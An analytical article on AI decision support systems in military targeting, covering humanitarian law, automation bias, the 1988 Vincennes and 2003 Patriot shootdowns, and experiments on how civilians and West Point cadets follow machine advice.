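# AI decision support in military targeting: automation bias, the threshold for force and depersonalised killing

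## What targeting decision support systems do, and the three harms attributed to them

A targeting decision support system (DSS) is software that analyses data and gives military staff assessments or recommendations about whom or what to attack. A person still decides, at least formally, whether to strike. Armed forces have used simpler decision aids for decades, for instance to calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer systems use machine learning. They learn statistical patterns from large sets of training examples and apply them to new data such as drone video or phone records. The US military's Project Maven and the Israeli army's Lavender are the best-known cases.

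Critics argue that targeting decision support systems lead people to defer to the machine's recommendation, make armed forces readier to use force, and depersonalise killing. Defenders reply that the same software lets staff consider more evidence before a strike and may spare civilians. Each of the three criticisms combines claims that need different evidence, and these claims are easiest to tell apart by looking at the targeting process.

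### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, divide the software into three types by function. Descriptive systems collect and organise past data. Predictive systems estimate, for example, how likely it is that someone belongs to an armed group. Prescriptive systems recommend a course of action, such as which target to hit first and with what. One product can do all three. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) also distinguishes software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets, meaning that it proposes a person or object for attack before anyone has approved the attack. Targeting is only one of many uses. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that such tools can help with nearly any military process that relies on large volumes of mixed data.

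An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI, and some classifications include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, write that the main difference between these weapons and a DSS is how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a combatant attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the same error by a DSS causes harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. A DSS can also be used in almost any phase of targeting, while autonomous weapons operate when a mission is under way.

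In practice, the same equipment can fall on either side of the boundary, depending on its setting. The US Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages targets by itself. Whether the law should treat the two categories alike is a separate dispute.

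### The rules on attacks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to every means and method of warfare, including AI. The ICRC adds that the duty to comply falls on the people who use a system, not on the system itself.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Fighters in an organised armed group are generally lawful targets. Civilians, including those who sympathise with the group, lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Additional Protocol I of 1977, a central treaty on the conduct of hostilities, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol.

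Even when a target is lawful, the proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule therefore permits some civilian deaths and sets no numerical limit. The test is what a reasonable commander would have expected from the information available at the time, so heavy civilian harm does not by itself prove a violation.

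Under the rule on precautions in attack, planners must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that keep civilian harm low, and call off the attack if it emerges that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Decision support software can make more verification feasible by speeding up checks, but it may leave less time for each target if it increases their number.

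### One target, from sensor data to assessment

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides the targeting cycle into six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, capabilities analysis, the commander's decision, execution and assessment. The phases overlap and repeat. In the first phase, before staff look for particular targets, the commander sets priorities and the criteria for identifying targets, and lists who may approve what. Blanchard and Bruun judge that AI's contribution to this phase is still more aspiration than reality.

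*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by the civilian-harm monitoring group Airwars and the AI Now Institute, illustrates the next steps with a fictional case. Critics wrote the story and built in a tight deadline, but it describes specifically who does what.

An army is watching a town across the border. Software scans satellite images for changes and flags twelve sites in one month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The army sets up a digital fence around the building, so that any phone crossing it triggers an alert. A phone crosses it and then sends a text message. Software intercepts and translates the message, and the translation contains the words "launching soon". The analyst on shift does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable.

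The system then uses telecoms data to match the phone to Christo, a 30-year-old man. A second model combines call records, social media and facial recognition footage to score residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the opposing army. Christo scores seven, which is the cut-off. About 30 per cent of his Facebook connections are members of that army, he has called its members six times in two weeks, and cameras have tracked him near one of its bases three times. A fighter's brother or a baker with a delivery round might produce the same data. The analyst must confirm or reject the score within three minutes, and confirms it without reading all the evidence. The system then generates an intelligence report for the unit's command.

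The confirmation is the last human decision in this part of the process and probably the smallest. Other people had already chosen which data to collect and which traits to count as evidence of membership, and had set the threshold at seven.

In the story, command signs off quickly, but US doctrine sets out more steps when a target is planned in advance. Staff open a folder on the proposed target and develop the target until it qualifies for a list of candidates. They may then ask intelligence agencies to vet it, which means checking that the target is what the folder claims. The Joint Chiefs make vetting optional and advise against using it for every target, because that would overload the agencies. The agencies' answers do not bind the commander. A board or similar body then validates the candidate, with advice from a military lawyer, by checking that it serves the commander's objectives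 and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the force's own orders on when it may fight. A separate no-strike list covers protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies.

Software can help to compile the target folder, rank candidate targets and draft the summary that the board reads. The board and the lawyer still make the judgement, but the value of that judgement depends on whether they can examine the underlying evidence. A lawyer who sees only a score and a summary cannot check whether the evidence supports them.

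Planners then match a weapon to the target. They have long used computer models to predict a bomb's effect from the target's size and hardness and the bomb's angle of fall. Newer software can also recommend a munition or refine the estimate of civilian harm. Under US doctrine, trained and certified staff normally make that estimate, and the Joint Chiefs specify that the decision to strike may not rest solely on a mechanistic or numeric process. The most sensitive cases go to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Finally, for planned operations, the commander approves, rejects or amends a ranked list of targets.

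The process described so far is deliberate targeting. When a target turns up during operations, usually within the current 24-hour period, staff use a faster process known in the doctrine as dynamic targeting, as in Christo's case. A surveillance drone reaches the community centre, and vision software labels some objects as crates and classifies four figures, by their size and gait, as males of military age. The analyst concludes that the crates hold weapons and recommends a strike before the trucks leave.

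If the commander agrees, tracking software can keep the trucks' position up to date while the crew check that the scene still matches the order, look for civilians, and release the weapon or abort. If the weapon can finish its approach alone after losing contact with its operator, the system is moving from decision support towards autonomy. Afterwards, software can compare images of the site and draft a damage report, but people have to establish who died. If they do not, and staff record Christo as a confirmed fighter, a mistake may later be used as training data.

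### The military case

The first argument for these systems is that satellites, drones and intercepts produce far more data than analysts can review. Nadibaidze and colleagues estimate that people would need anything from days to years to get through it. Video of a family moving into a building can't help protect them if nobody watches it. The second argument is that commanders want to understand a situation and act before the enemy does. Correctly identifying a rocket launcher is of little use once it has driven away.

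Analysts also get tired and miss things at the end of a night shift, whereas software applies the same criteria at every hour. Blanchard and Bruun describe the intended gain as better, faster and more consistent human decisions, with people free to think about the harder questions instead of sifting everything by hand.

Civilians might also benefit. Planners could use AI to map water and power systems before choosing a weapon, or to warn residents of a danger zone in time to flee. The ICRC accepts that well-designed and properly used systems may help to avoid or reduce civilian harm, provided they support human decisions rather than replace them. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI*, however, finds proponents' claims of fewer human errors and less civilian harm hard to reconcile with reports from recent wars.

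Unaided analysts also misread video and believe bad informants, so a fair test of the software compares staff who have it with staff who do not, in the same war and under the same orders. The result will depend heavily on what commanders do with the time they save. If software cuts the search for a target from six hours to one, the staff can spend the other five on verification or on finding five more targets. The humanitarian argument assumes that much of that time will go to verification.

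### Deference to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its reliability warrants. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation. For example, the analyst acts on a faulty translation of the message, which really said that a shop was "opening soon". In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, a children's class still meets in the back room of the community centre, but nobody checks because no alert appears.

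People also err by trusting a system too little. *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* (Nadibaidze, 2024) discusses both over-trust and under-trust, or algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an automated recommendation that should have been followed. Under-trust can also kill civilians, for example when an officer overrides a correct warning that a house is occupied.

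The aim is calibrated reliance, which means trusting an aid as much as its accuracy in the present conditions justifies. A high rate of agreement therefore does not prove bias. If nine in ten recommendations are right, an analyst who accepts those nine and rejects the tenth has made no mistakes, but it is hard to tell which one is wrong. Blanchard and Bruun point out that AI systems tend to fail in settings they were not designed for, and that users may find these failures hard to predict or notice. Accuracy measured on one front may be a poor guide to accuracy in a city a year later.

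Airwars treats the three-minute limit as increasing the risk of automation bias. This is plausible, but haste alone could explain the same behaviour, because an analyst with three minutes might equally have approved a colleague's report with little scrutiny. Showing that the machine affected the analyst's scrutiny requires a comparison with decisions made on human advice or with no advice.

### Three thresholds and the number of strikes

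Critics who warn that AI lowers the threshold for force may mean any of three thresholds. The resort threshold concerns how readily leaders start or escalate the use of force. It might fall if a government came to believe that its strikes would be quick, accurate and cheap. The identification threshold is how much evidence an armed force requires before it counts a person or object as a target. In Christo's town, it would fall if the army lowered the cut-off from seven to six. The accepted-harm threshold is how much expected civilian harm the force tolerates in a strike. It falls, in the sense of offering less protection, when a commander who used to accept two expected civilian deaths for a given kind of target accepts ten.

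These thresholds can change independently, and different people control them. Political leaders decide whether to go to war, while commanders and their staffs set evidence standards and limits on civilian harm within the law, often more strictly than it requires. A force could demand better evidence of identity while tolerating more bystander deaths. Any of these changes can also come from an order, with no software involved, so it is hard to tell afterwards what the technology caused.

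The number of strikes can rise even if all three thresholds (for going to war, for evidence about a target and for acceptable civilian harm) stay the same. For example, a staff might examine ten candidates a day and strike four. If new software supplies fifty candidates of the same quality and the staff keeps pace, it will strike twenty. If one strike in ten hits the wrong person, the wrong strikes rise from two every five days to two every day. The proportionality test applies to each attack separately, so all twenty strikes may pass it even though the daily toll is five times as high.

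This happens only if finding targets was the bottleneck. The Joint Chiefs note that a draft target list may already contain more targets than the available forces can engage, so planners draw a cut line through it. New software would give an army short of aircraft or bombs more targets to choose from, but it might not lead to more strikes.

### Two senses of depersonalisation

In one sense, depersonalisation means that an army treats the people it attacks as data. The commander sees Christo as a phone number, a set of contacts and a score of seven. The objection is moral, and it can hold even if the score is correct, because it concerns how the army regarded him.

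The other sense concerns the attackers, and the claim is that working with machine recommendations weakens their sense of having chosen to kill. Nadibaidze and colleagues quote the political scientist Charli Carpenter, who worries less that robots will replace human decision-makers than that human decision-making will become robotic. Researchers can test this psychological claim by measuring how responsible people feel and how they behave with and without the machine's advice.

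Either sense of depersonalisation can occur without the other. An analyst who knows a man only as a score may still feel responsible for the decision, while a soldier who sees the man's face may feel that the choice belonged to whoever gave the order. Distance from the victim is not new, since artillery crews were firing at grid references long before anyone assigned scores to a population.

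## Aegis in 1988, Patriot in 2003 and the first laboratory studies of automation bias

Air defence crews worked with computerised aids long before armies used machine learning to look for targets. Engineers wrote the rules these older systems used to track and sort objects, and crews had minutes or seconds to decide whether to fire. The US Navy's Aegis and the US Army's Patriot were both involved in fatal mistakes, and investigators could check much of what the crews remembered against recorded data.

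### Seven minutes aboard the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that combines long-range radar, computers that track many aircraft at once, and consoles from which the crew direct missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Department of Defense inquiry, reported in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes, which had recorded the aircraft's position, height and signals.

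Iranian boats had fired on the Vincennes's helicopter, and the ship opened fire on them at 06:43 GMT. It was still fighting them four minutes later when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airfield used by both civilian and military aircraft. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend. US crews had standing orders to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". This set a low identification threshold, because the crew could suspect an aircraft without evidence but needed evidence to clear it.

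At 06:47 the ship's radar picked up the airliner at 47 nautical miles. The airliner's transponder, a device that answers identification queries with a code, was replying in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. The identification supervisor looked at the airline timetable. At about 06:50 he reported a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He announced over the ship's internal voice circuit that the aircraft was a possible F-14.

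Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had attached another aircraft's signal to the airliner. The supervisor had selected the airliner on his display as it left the runway, but the zone from which the display collected replies stayed near Bandar Abbas for about 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the code, and atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. Based on that single reading, another crew member then tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen, where anyone who looked up could see it.

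At 06:51 the ship's crew told their superiors that they intended to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The superiors agreed but told the crew to warn the aircraft first. They had no live data link to check the identification themselves. One officer on the ship jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge this. When the aircraft reached 20 miles he held his fire, because the ship had detected none of the radar emissions expected from a fighter.

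Meanwhile one of the ship's guns had jammed, and the Vincennes had turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and equipment fell from the desks. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began to report that it was descending. The tapes show that it was climbing the whole time, from 11,000 feet at 15 miles to 12,370 feet at 12 miles. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05, and the first missile struck 38 seconds later, at 13,500 feet.

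Rogers had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds. He could have waited longer, but the ship's missiles became less effective inside 10 miles, and Iran had air-launched missiles with a range of up to 13 miles. The crew had also sent repeated radio warnings and got no answer. Fogarty thought that the airliner's pilots, busy with the climb, were probably not listening to the emergency frequency, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

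The captain's air warfare adviser could have checked the altitude in a moment on the console in front of him, but he passed on the shouted reports of a descent. He later told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He deferred to trusted colleagues without question, much as critics of automation fear people will defer to machines, although no machine recommendation was involved.

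The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain judged the aircraft no threat, and two of his operators said they had reported it as an airliner. The comparison is imperfect, since the Sides was not in the gun battle and the aircraft was not flying towards it.

### Whether Aegis identified the airliner

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, present the case as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected this output. The official findings do not support so strong a claim. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked. Its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one.

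Aegis accurately recorded a steady climb and a Mode III code, and it never recorded the military code that had alarmed the crew. These facts fitted an airliner, but a military aircraft can also climb and send a Mode III code. People had given the track its only identity, first "assumed enemy" and then "F-14", so a crew that trusted every label on the screen would still have misidentified the aircraft. The crew's mistake was failing to consult correct measurements. That requires a different remedy from rejecting a correct recommendation, which the crew never had.

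Fogarty concluded more narrowly that Rogers "might not have engaged" had he relied solely on the data from his combat system. The senior officers who reviewed his report disagreed even about this. General George Crist of Central Command thought that the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, and argued that Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft much as he treated a supposed F-14. If Crowe was right, the standing order and the shortage of time mattered more than any misreading. The tapes cannot resolve this dispute because they record the aircraft's altitude but not Rogers's reasons for firing.

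It is also uncertain why the petty officer reported a descent. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. Fogarty thought the petty officer might simply have read out the range, which others mistook for the altitude. The crew's memories were also unreliable. One sailor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet, a height it passed through only as it fell after the missiles hit. Crowe at first told the public that the aircraft had been diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

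Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* summed up the leaked findings in its headline, which separates human error from equipment too neatly. The equipment worked as its designers intended, but their design left altitude off the large screens and required an operator to move the identification zone by hand. Fogarty recommended changing both. He also cleared everyone on board of negligence, and Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran. These are the US military's judgements of its own conduct, so they deserve more caution than the altitude data, which the Sides corroborated.

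### The Patriot batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews made nearly the opposite mistake. Late on 22 March 2003 GMT, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The crew fired, killing both airmen. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide.

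The software classified objects by their flight profile and other features, including whether they answered an identification query. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world. The RAF Board of Inquiry thought they should have been limited to the threat from Iraq. The descending Tornado met the criteria. Its identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not show, so it did not reply to the battery's encrypted query. A second, unencrypted query might have helped, but nobody had loaded the codes for it into the battery's equipment.

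If the crew had waited instead of firing, the Tornado would probably have survived, because the computer was likely to reclassify it once its flight path changed. But if the object had been a real missile, waiting might have allowed it to destroy their radar and kill them. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they reached their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The Board judged that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly.

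Patriot crews learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Ministry of Defence lists this among eight contributory factors, and adds that the training had neglected false alarms. The accident is good evidence that a crew followed a wrong classification, an error of commission, but weaker evidence of automation bias, because the crew had little to check the computer against. A more sceptical crew in the same position might also have fired. The adviser on the Vincennes, by contrast, could have corrected his mistake by looking at his console.

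On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Their agreement was a weak safeguard if they all relied on the same kind of classification. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that soldiers had also violated launch procedures, and that the summary Central Command released did not explain the misidentification. The public record therefore gives no reliable account of how long the operators had to decide or what they could have checked.

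The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined both shootdowns. It reported that the software had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The first was the Tornado, so the second must have been the F/A-18. The Board criticised the identification equipment, the poor links between air defence units, and Patriot's largely automatic operation, which relied on operators trained to trust the software. This design suits a heavy missile attack, when hesitation can be fatal. In Iraq, however, the batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

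With numbers like these, even a very accurate classifier can produce many false alarms. If the software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms over 41,000 flights, alongside nine genuine ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, would be about 69 per cent. A crew told that the system was right about friendly aircraft 99.99 per cent of the time would badly misjudge how far to trust an alarm.

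Some operators evidently doubted the computer. An article in the AI Incident Database quotes a report, based on a journalist's time with a Patriot battery, that compared the computer's false targets to a bad science fiction film. But a crew that doubts the computer still needs a way to tell which targets are false.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control. It also called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Of the nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, it counted eight as intercepted and the ninth as probably intercepted, and none did any damage. A slower procedure might have spared the aircraft but also let a missile through. The acceptable delay depends on the likely mix of friendly and hostile objects, and the crew of a single battery cannot work out that mix in one minute.

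### An imperfect aid in the laboratory

Neither disaster shows what the same crew would have done without the computer. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, a 1999 paper by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, compared people doing the same task with and without a computerised aid. In a simulated flight task, students had to keep a marker on target while watching a set of gauges and responding when a reading required action. For some of them, the aid monitored the same gauges and told them when to act and what to do.

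The aid was very reliable but not perfect. The gauges were always right, and the participants knew this. At certain points the experimenters had the aid give no prompt when a gauge reading required action, or recommend a step that the gauge readings contradicted. Anyone who kept watching the gauges could avoid both kinds of error.

When the aid gave no alert, students who had it missed about 41 per cent of the events, while those without an aid missed about 3 per cent of the same events. This difference in errors of omission is the clearest result, because the groups had the same gauges and differed in whether they had the aid. Having the aid led students to stop looking for themselves, even though it hid nothing from them.

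Students with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations in roughly two cases out of three, although these contradicted the gauges and their training. The unaided group received no recommendations, so it has no matching rate. The result therefore cannot show whether students would have resisted the same advice from a person, and the adviser on the Vincennes is a reason to doubt that they would have. More recent experiments on identifying aircraft have included human advice as a comparison.

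The participants were students in a simple simulation, with no lives at stake and no professional experience of the equipment. Trained crews may check more carefully, or they may have learned over hundreds of uneventful hours that checking is a waste of effort. The size of the effect in the 1999 experiment is therefore a poor guide to its size in a command post, but the experiment does show that an aid can make people worse at noticing something in plain view.

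### Why a reliable aid can weaken the check

A 2016 review by the health informatics researchers David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, as quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with aids that were constantly highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied between high and low.

A plausible explanation is that checking takes attention and, when an aid is consistently accurate, almost never finds an error. After a hundred checks that find nothing, an operator with other work to do will reasonably look less often. When an aid has periods of poor accuracy, its users keep seeing that it can fail. Training can also show them this. After the Vincennes disaster, Fogarty recommended that missile exercises include drones flying like airliners close to simulated hostile targets. The Patriot crews of 2003, whose training had not focused on false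 alarms, had less chance to learn what a wrong classification looked like.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. The quoted finding is slightly different, since it compares steady accuracy with varying accuracy, not high with low. Even if the conclusion is right, armed forces may still be better off with the more accurate aid, because fewer errors may get through. Suppose one aid errs once in 100 decisions and its operator catches a fifth of the errors, while another errs ten times in 100 and its warier operator catches four-fifths. On average, 0.8 errors per 100 decisions get through with the first aid and two with the second.

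The more accurate aid is still safer per decision, but the human check is much less effective. An army that assumes its staff will catch four errors in five will underestimate the number that reach the point of attack. If the more accurate aid also lets staff make three times as many decisions, more errors get through in total than with the less accurate one.

### From air defence to target nomination

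A human check can fail because people overlook accurate data, as on the Vincennes, or because they act on a wrong classification, as in Kuwait. Telling crews to trust the computer more would not have helped the Patriot battery, and the greater operator control that the Defense Science Board proposed for Patriot would not by itself have helped the Vincennes, where operators already had it. A person made the decision to fire in both cases, so safety depends less on having a person there than on whether that person has independent evidence, the time to consult it and a reason to look.

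The analogy with today's targeting software is limited. Aegis and Patriot crews were defending themselves against what they took to be an incoming attack, and judged fast-moving objects by height, speed and radio signals. Software that nominates people for attack uses much vaguer evidence, such as a person's contacts and movements, and its users may have hours or days to examine it. They therefore cannot always cite the lack of time that both inquiries treated as a major factor. Where commanders set a deadline of a few minutes for a target that poses no immediate danger, they create the time pressure themselves.

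An early label can still spread as it did in 1988, when a tag on a screen led a whole room to treat one doubtful signal as fact. An old entry in a target database can have the same effect for years, a concern that returned with the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Modern equipment has not ended mistaken identity in air defence either. Fabey reports in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* that a US cruiser shot down one of the navy's own jets over the Red Sea in December 2024, though both aviators survived.

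Air defence crews tend to find out when they are wrong. When Flight 655 failed to arrive in Dubai, the US command knew within hours that an airliner was overdue. But an analyst who approves a strike on a misidentified man may never learn of the mistake, particularly if the damage report lists him as a fighter. The software will then seem to have been right again, and the analyst may spend less time checking its next recommendation.

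## The aircraft identification experiment in nine countries and at West Point

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested human and machine advice on the same aircraft identification task. In 2022 they surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The journal version appeared in 2024. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets followed wrong machine advice less than half as often as civilians of similar age and education.

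This is some of the first experimental evidence on automation bias among future officers. It is easy to misread because the published percentages use different denominators and participants could check the aircraft far more easily than an analyst can check most targets.

### One aircraft, two answers

Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft, with no time limit and with feedback on each answer, before doing ten test rounds.

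In an easier round, the participant sees an aircraft with partly obscured features and has 10 seconds to identify it as friendly or enemy. Suppose she answers "friendly". She then reads that an AI algorithm, which "has undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions", has identified the aircraft as an enemy. After a reminder of her first answer, she gives a final one, either keeping "friendly" or switching to "enemy".

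In other rounds the adviser is a human analyst, or the message says that the adviser is still in testing and training. Horowitz and Kahn call these descriptions high and low confidence, and they used the same wording for people and algorithms. In about one round in nine, the participant gets no advice and her first answer stands. The last five rounds are harder because she has only 7 seconds and one of the three features is completely hidden.

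The researchers randomly assigned whether the advice was right. They used equal numbers of correct and incorrect conditions, so the advice was probably wrong about half the time, even when the message described extensive testing. This gave them many errors to study, but it makes it hard to say how much participants should have relied on the advice, because the description justified much more trust than the adviser's actual accuracy did.

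The main measure was how often participants switched answers, whether the advice was right or wrong. In the practice rounds, the average participant identified 2.65 of five aircraft correctly, barely more than by guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to adopt a well-tested adviser's answer, so frequent switching in this experiment is not the same as automation bias.

### Algorithms and human analysts

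Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. The results do not show a general preference for machines. When the message described extensive testing, participants switched most often for the human analyst, but when the adviser was still in training, they switched more often for the algorithm. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to an inexperienced analyst, whom they expect to make many mistakes.

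More skilled participants relied less on the algorithm. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong switched their answers more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, while those with a perfect score did so 18 per cent of the time. Participants at every skill level switched about 24 per cent of the time after advice from a well-tested human analyst, so the best performers gave more weight to the human's advice than to the algorithm's.

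People also switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds. It is unclear whether haste caused this, because those rounds also hid a feature, and it is reasonable to rely more on advice when you can see less. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, describes earlier findings on the effect of time pressure as inconsistent and suggests that the effect may depend on the task.

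### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI, using two quiz questions, exposure to the subject, and experience with programming and AI applications. They then estimated the probability that people with each score would switch their answer after AI advice, holding other characteristics constant. The probability was 20 per cent at the lowest score, peaked at 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent at the highest score.

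They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their competence. On this account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little have heard what it can do but not where it fails, and those who know most can judge both.

The falling part of the curve is less certain than the rising part. Horowitz and Kahn's coefficients put the peak at about 0.42 on the 0-to-1 index, but three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. The unadjusted averages peak much lower, near the typical participant. Very few people were at the expert end, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

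A higher switching rate could also mean that people accepted more good advice. Horowitz and Kahn provide better evidence on this point for participants who had done badly in practice. They looked at these participants' switches from a wrong answer to a right one, or the reverse. Only about half of these switches were improvements among those with the least AI background, and the share rose to nearly 70 per cent as background increased. This suggests that more knowledgeable participants were better at choosing when to take advice, and did not merely take it less often.

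The researchers could not assign AI knowledge at random, so some other trait that leads people to learn about AI may explain part of the pattern. If the knowledge itself is responsible, a short introductory course could do harm by making wary staff confident in a system without teaching them how it fails.

### The cadets and their comparison group

Kahn and colleagues recruited the cadets from a compulsory course in international relations. The course director emailed 529 of them, offering a tiny amount of course credit for completing the survey, and 236 did. The researchers compared these cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

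The cadets identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, and the civilians 52 per cent. The cadets also had a higher average score for AI background, 0.41 against 0.25. More of the cadets saw beneficial uses for AI, but more also called it dangerous. On balance, they rejected the statement that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians on balance accepted it.

In the test rounds, the cadets changed their answers less often than the civilians. Kahn and colleagues give the switching rates as 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians in their summary tables, but as 6.5 and 11.6 per cent in the text, and do not explain the difference. In both sets of figures, the cadets switched roughly three-fifths as often.

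The cadets switched more often when the adviser was better tested: in 8.5 per cent of rounds with a high-confidence adviser and 4.6 per cent with a low-confidence one. Whether the adviser was an algorithm (6.5 per cent) or a human (6.1 per cent) made almost no difference. The civilians' rates hardly varied with either factor. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' pattern as a sign of calibrated reliance. It was a sensible response to the information the cadets had, although the well-tested advisers in this experiment were no more accurate than the others.

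### Different denominators

Kahn and colleagues measured errors, rather than just switching, by looking at AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the visible features.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Civilians | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
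| Adjusted probability of following advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The 9.0 and 3.9 per cent are shares of all the rounds in the first row, including the half or so in which the advice was correct and nobody could have made the error. The figures in the last row cover only rounds with wrong advice. They also adjust for differences in AI background, attitudes to AI, practice score, age and sex, but they are higher mainly because the denominator is smaller. Dividing 143 errors by the roughly 796 rounds with wrong advice gives 18 per cent.

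The last row is therefore the more useful measure of how often someone accepts a machine's mistake. Cadets did so about one time in 12, and civilians more than one time in six. These estimates are fairly rough, and the one for cadets is based on only 20 errors. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the civilians.

A more serious problem is that the 229 rejections counted as algorithm aversion probably include cadets who kept their first answer because the algorithm agreed with it. If about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds had correct advice, 229 real rejections would mean that they refused correct advice almost nine times in ten, which is much less likely.

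Kahn and colleagues write that they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals suggest that they included all the easier rounds with AI advice. Multiplying 236 cadets by five easier rounds, and by the 44 per cent of rounds that had AI advice, gives 519, close to the 516 in the table. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the first answer only about half the time, so selecting for contradictions would have left about 260 rounds.

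As a rough estimate, if the cadets' first answers were right as often in these rounds as in practice, 77 per cent of the time, the cadet would already have agreed with the algorithm in about 199 of the 258 rounds with correct advice. In the other 59, the cadet's first answer would have been wrong. The cadets switched in 29 of these and kept a wrong answer in 30. Real rejections of correct advice would then make up about 6 per cent of all AI-advised rounds instead of 44 per cent.

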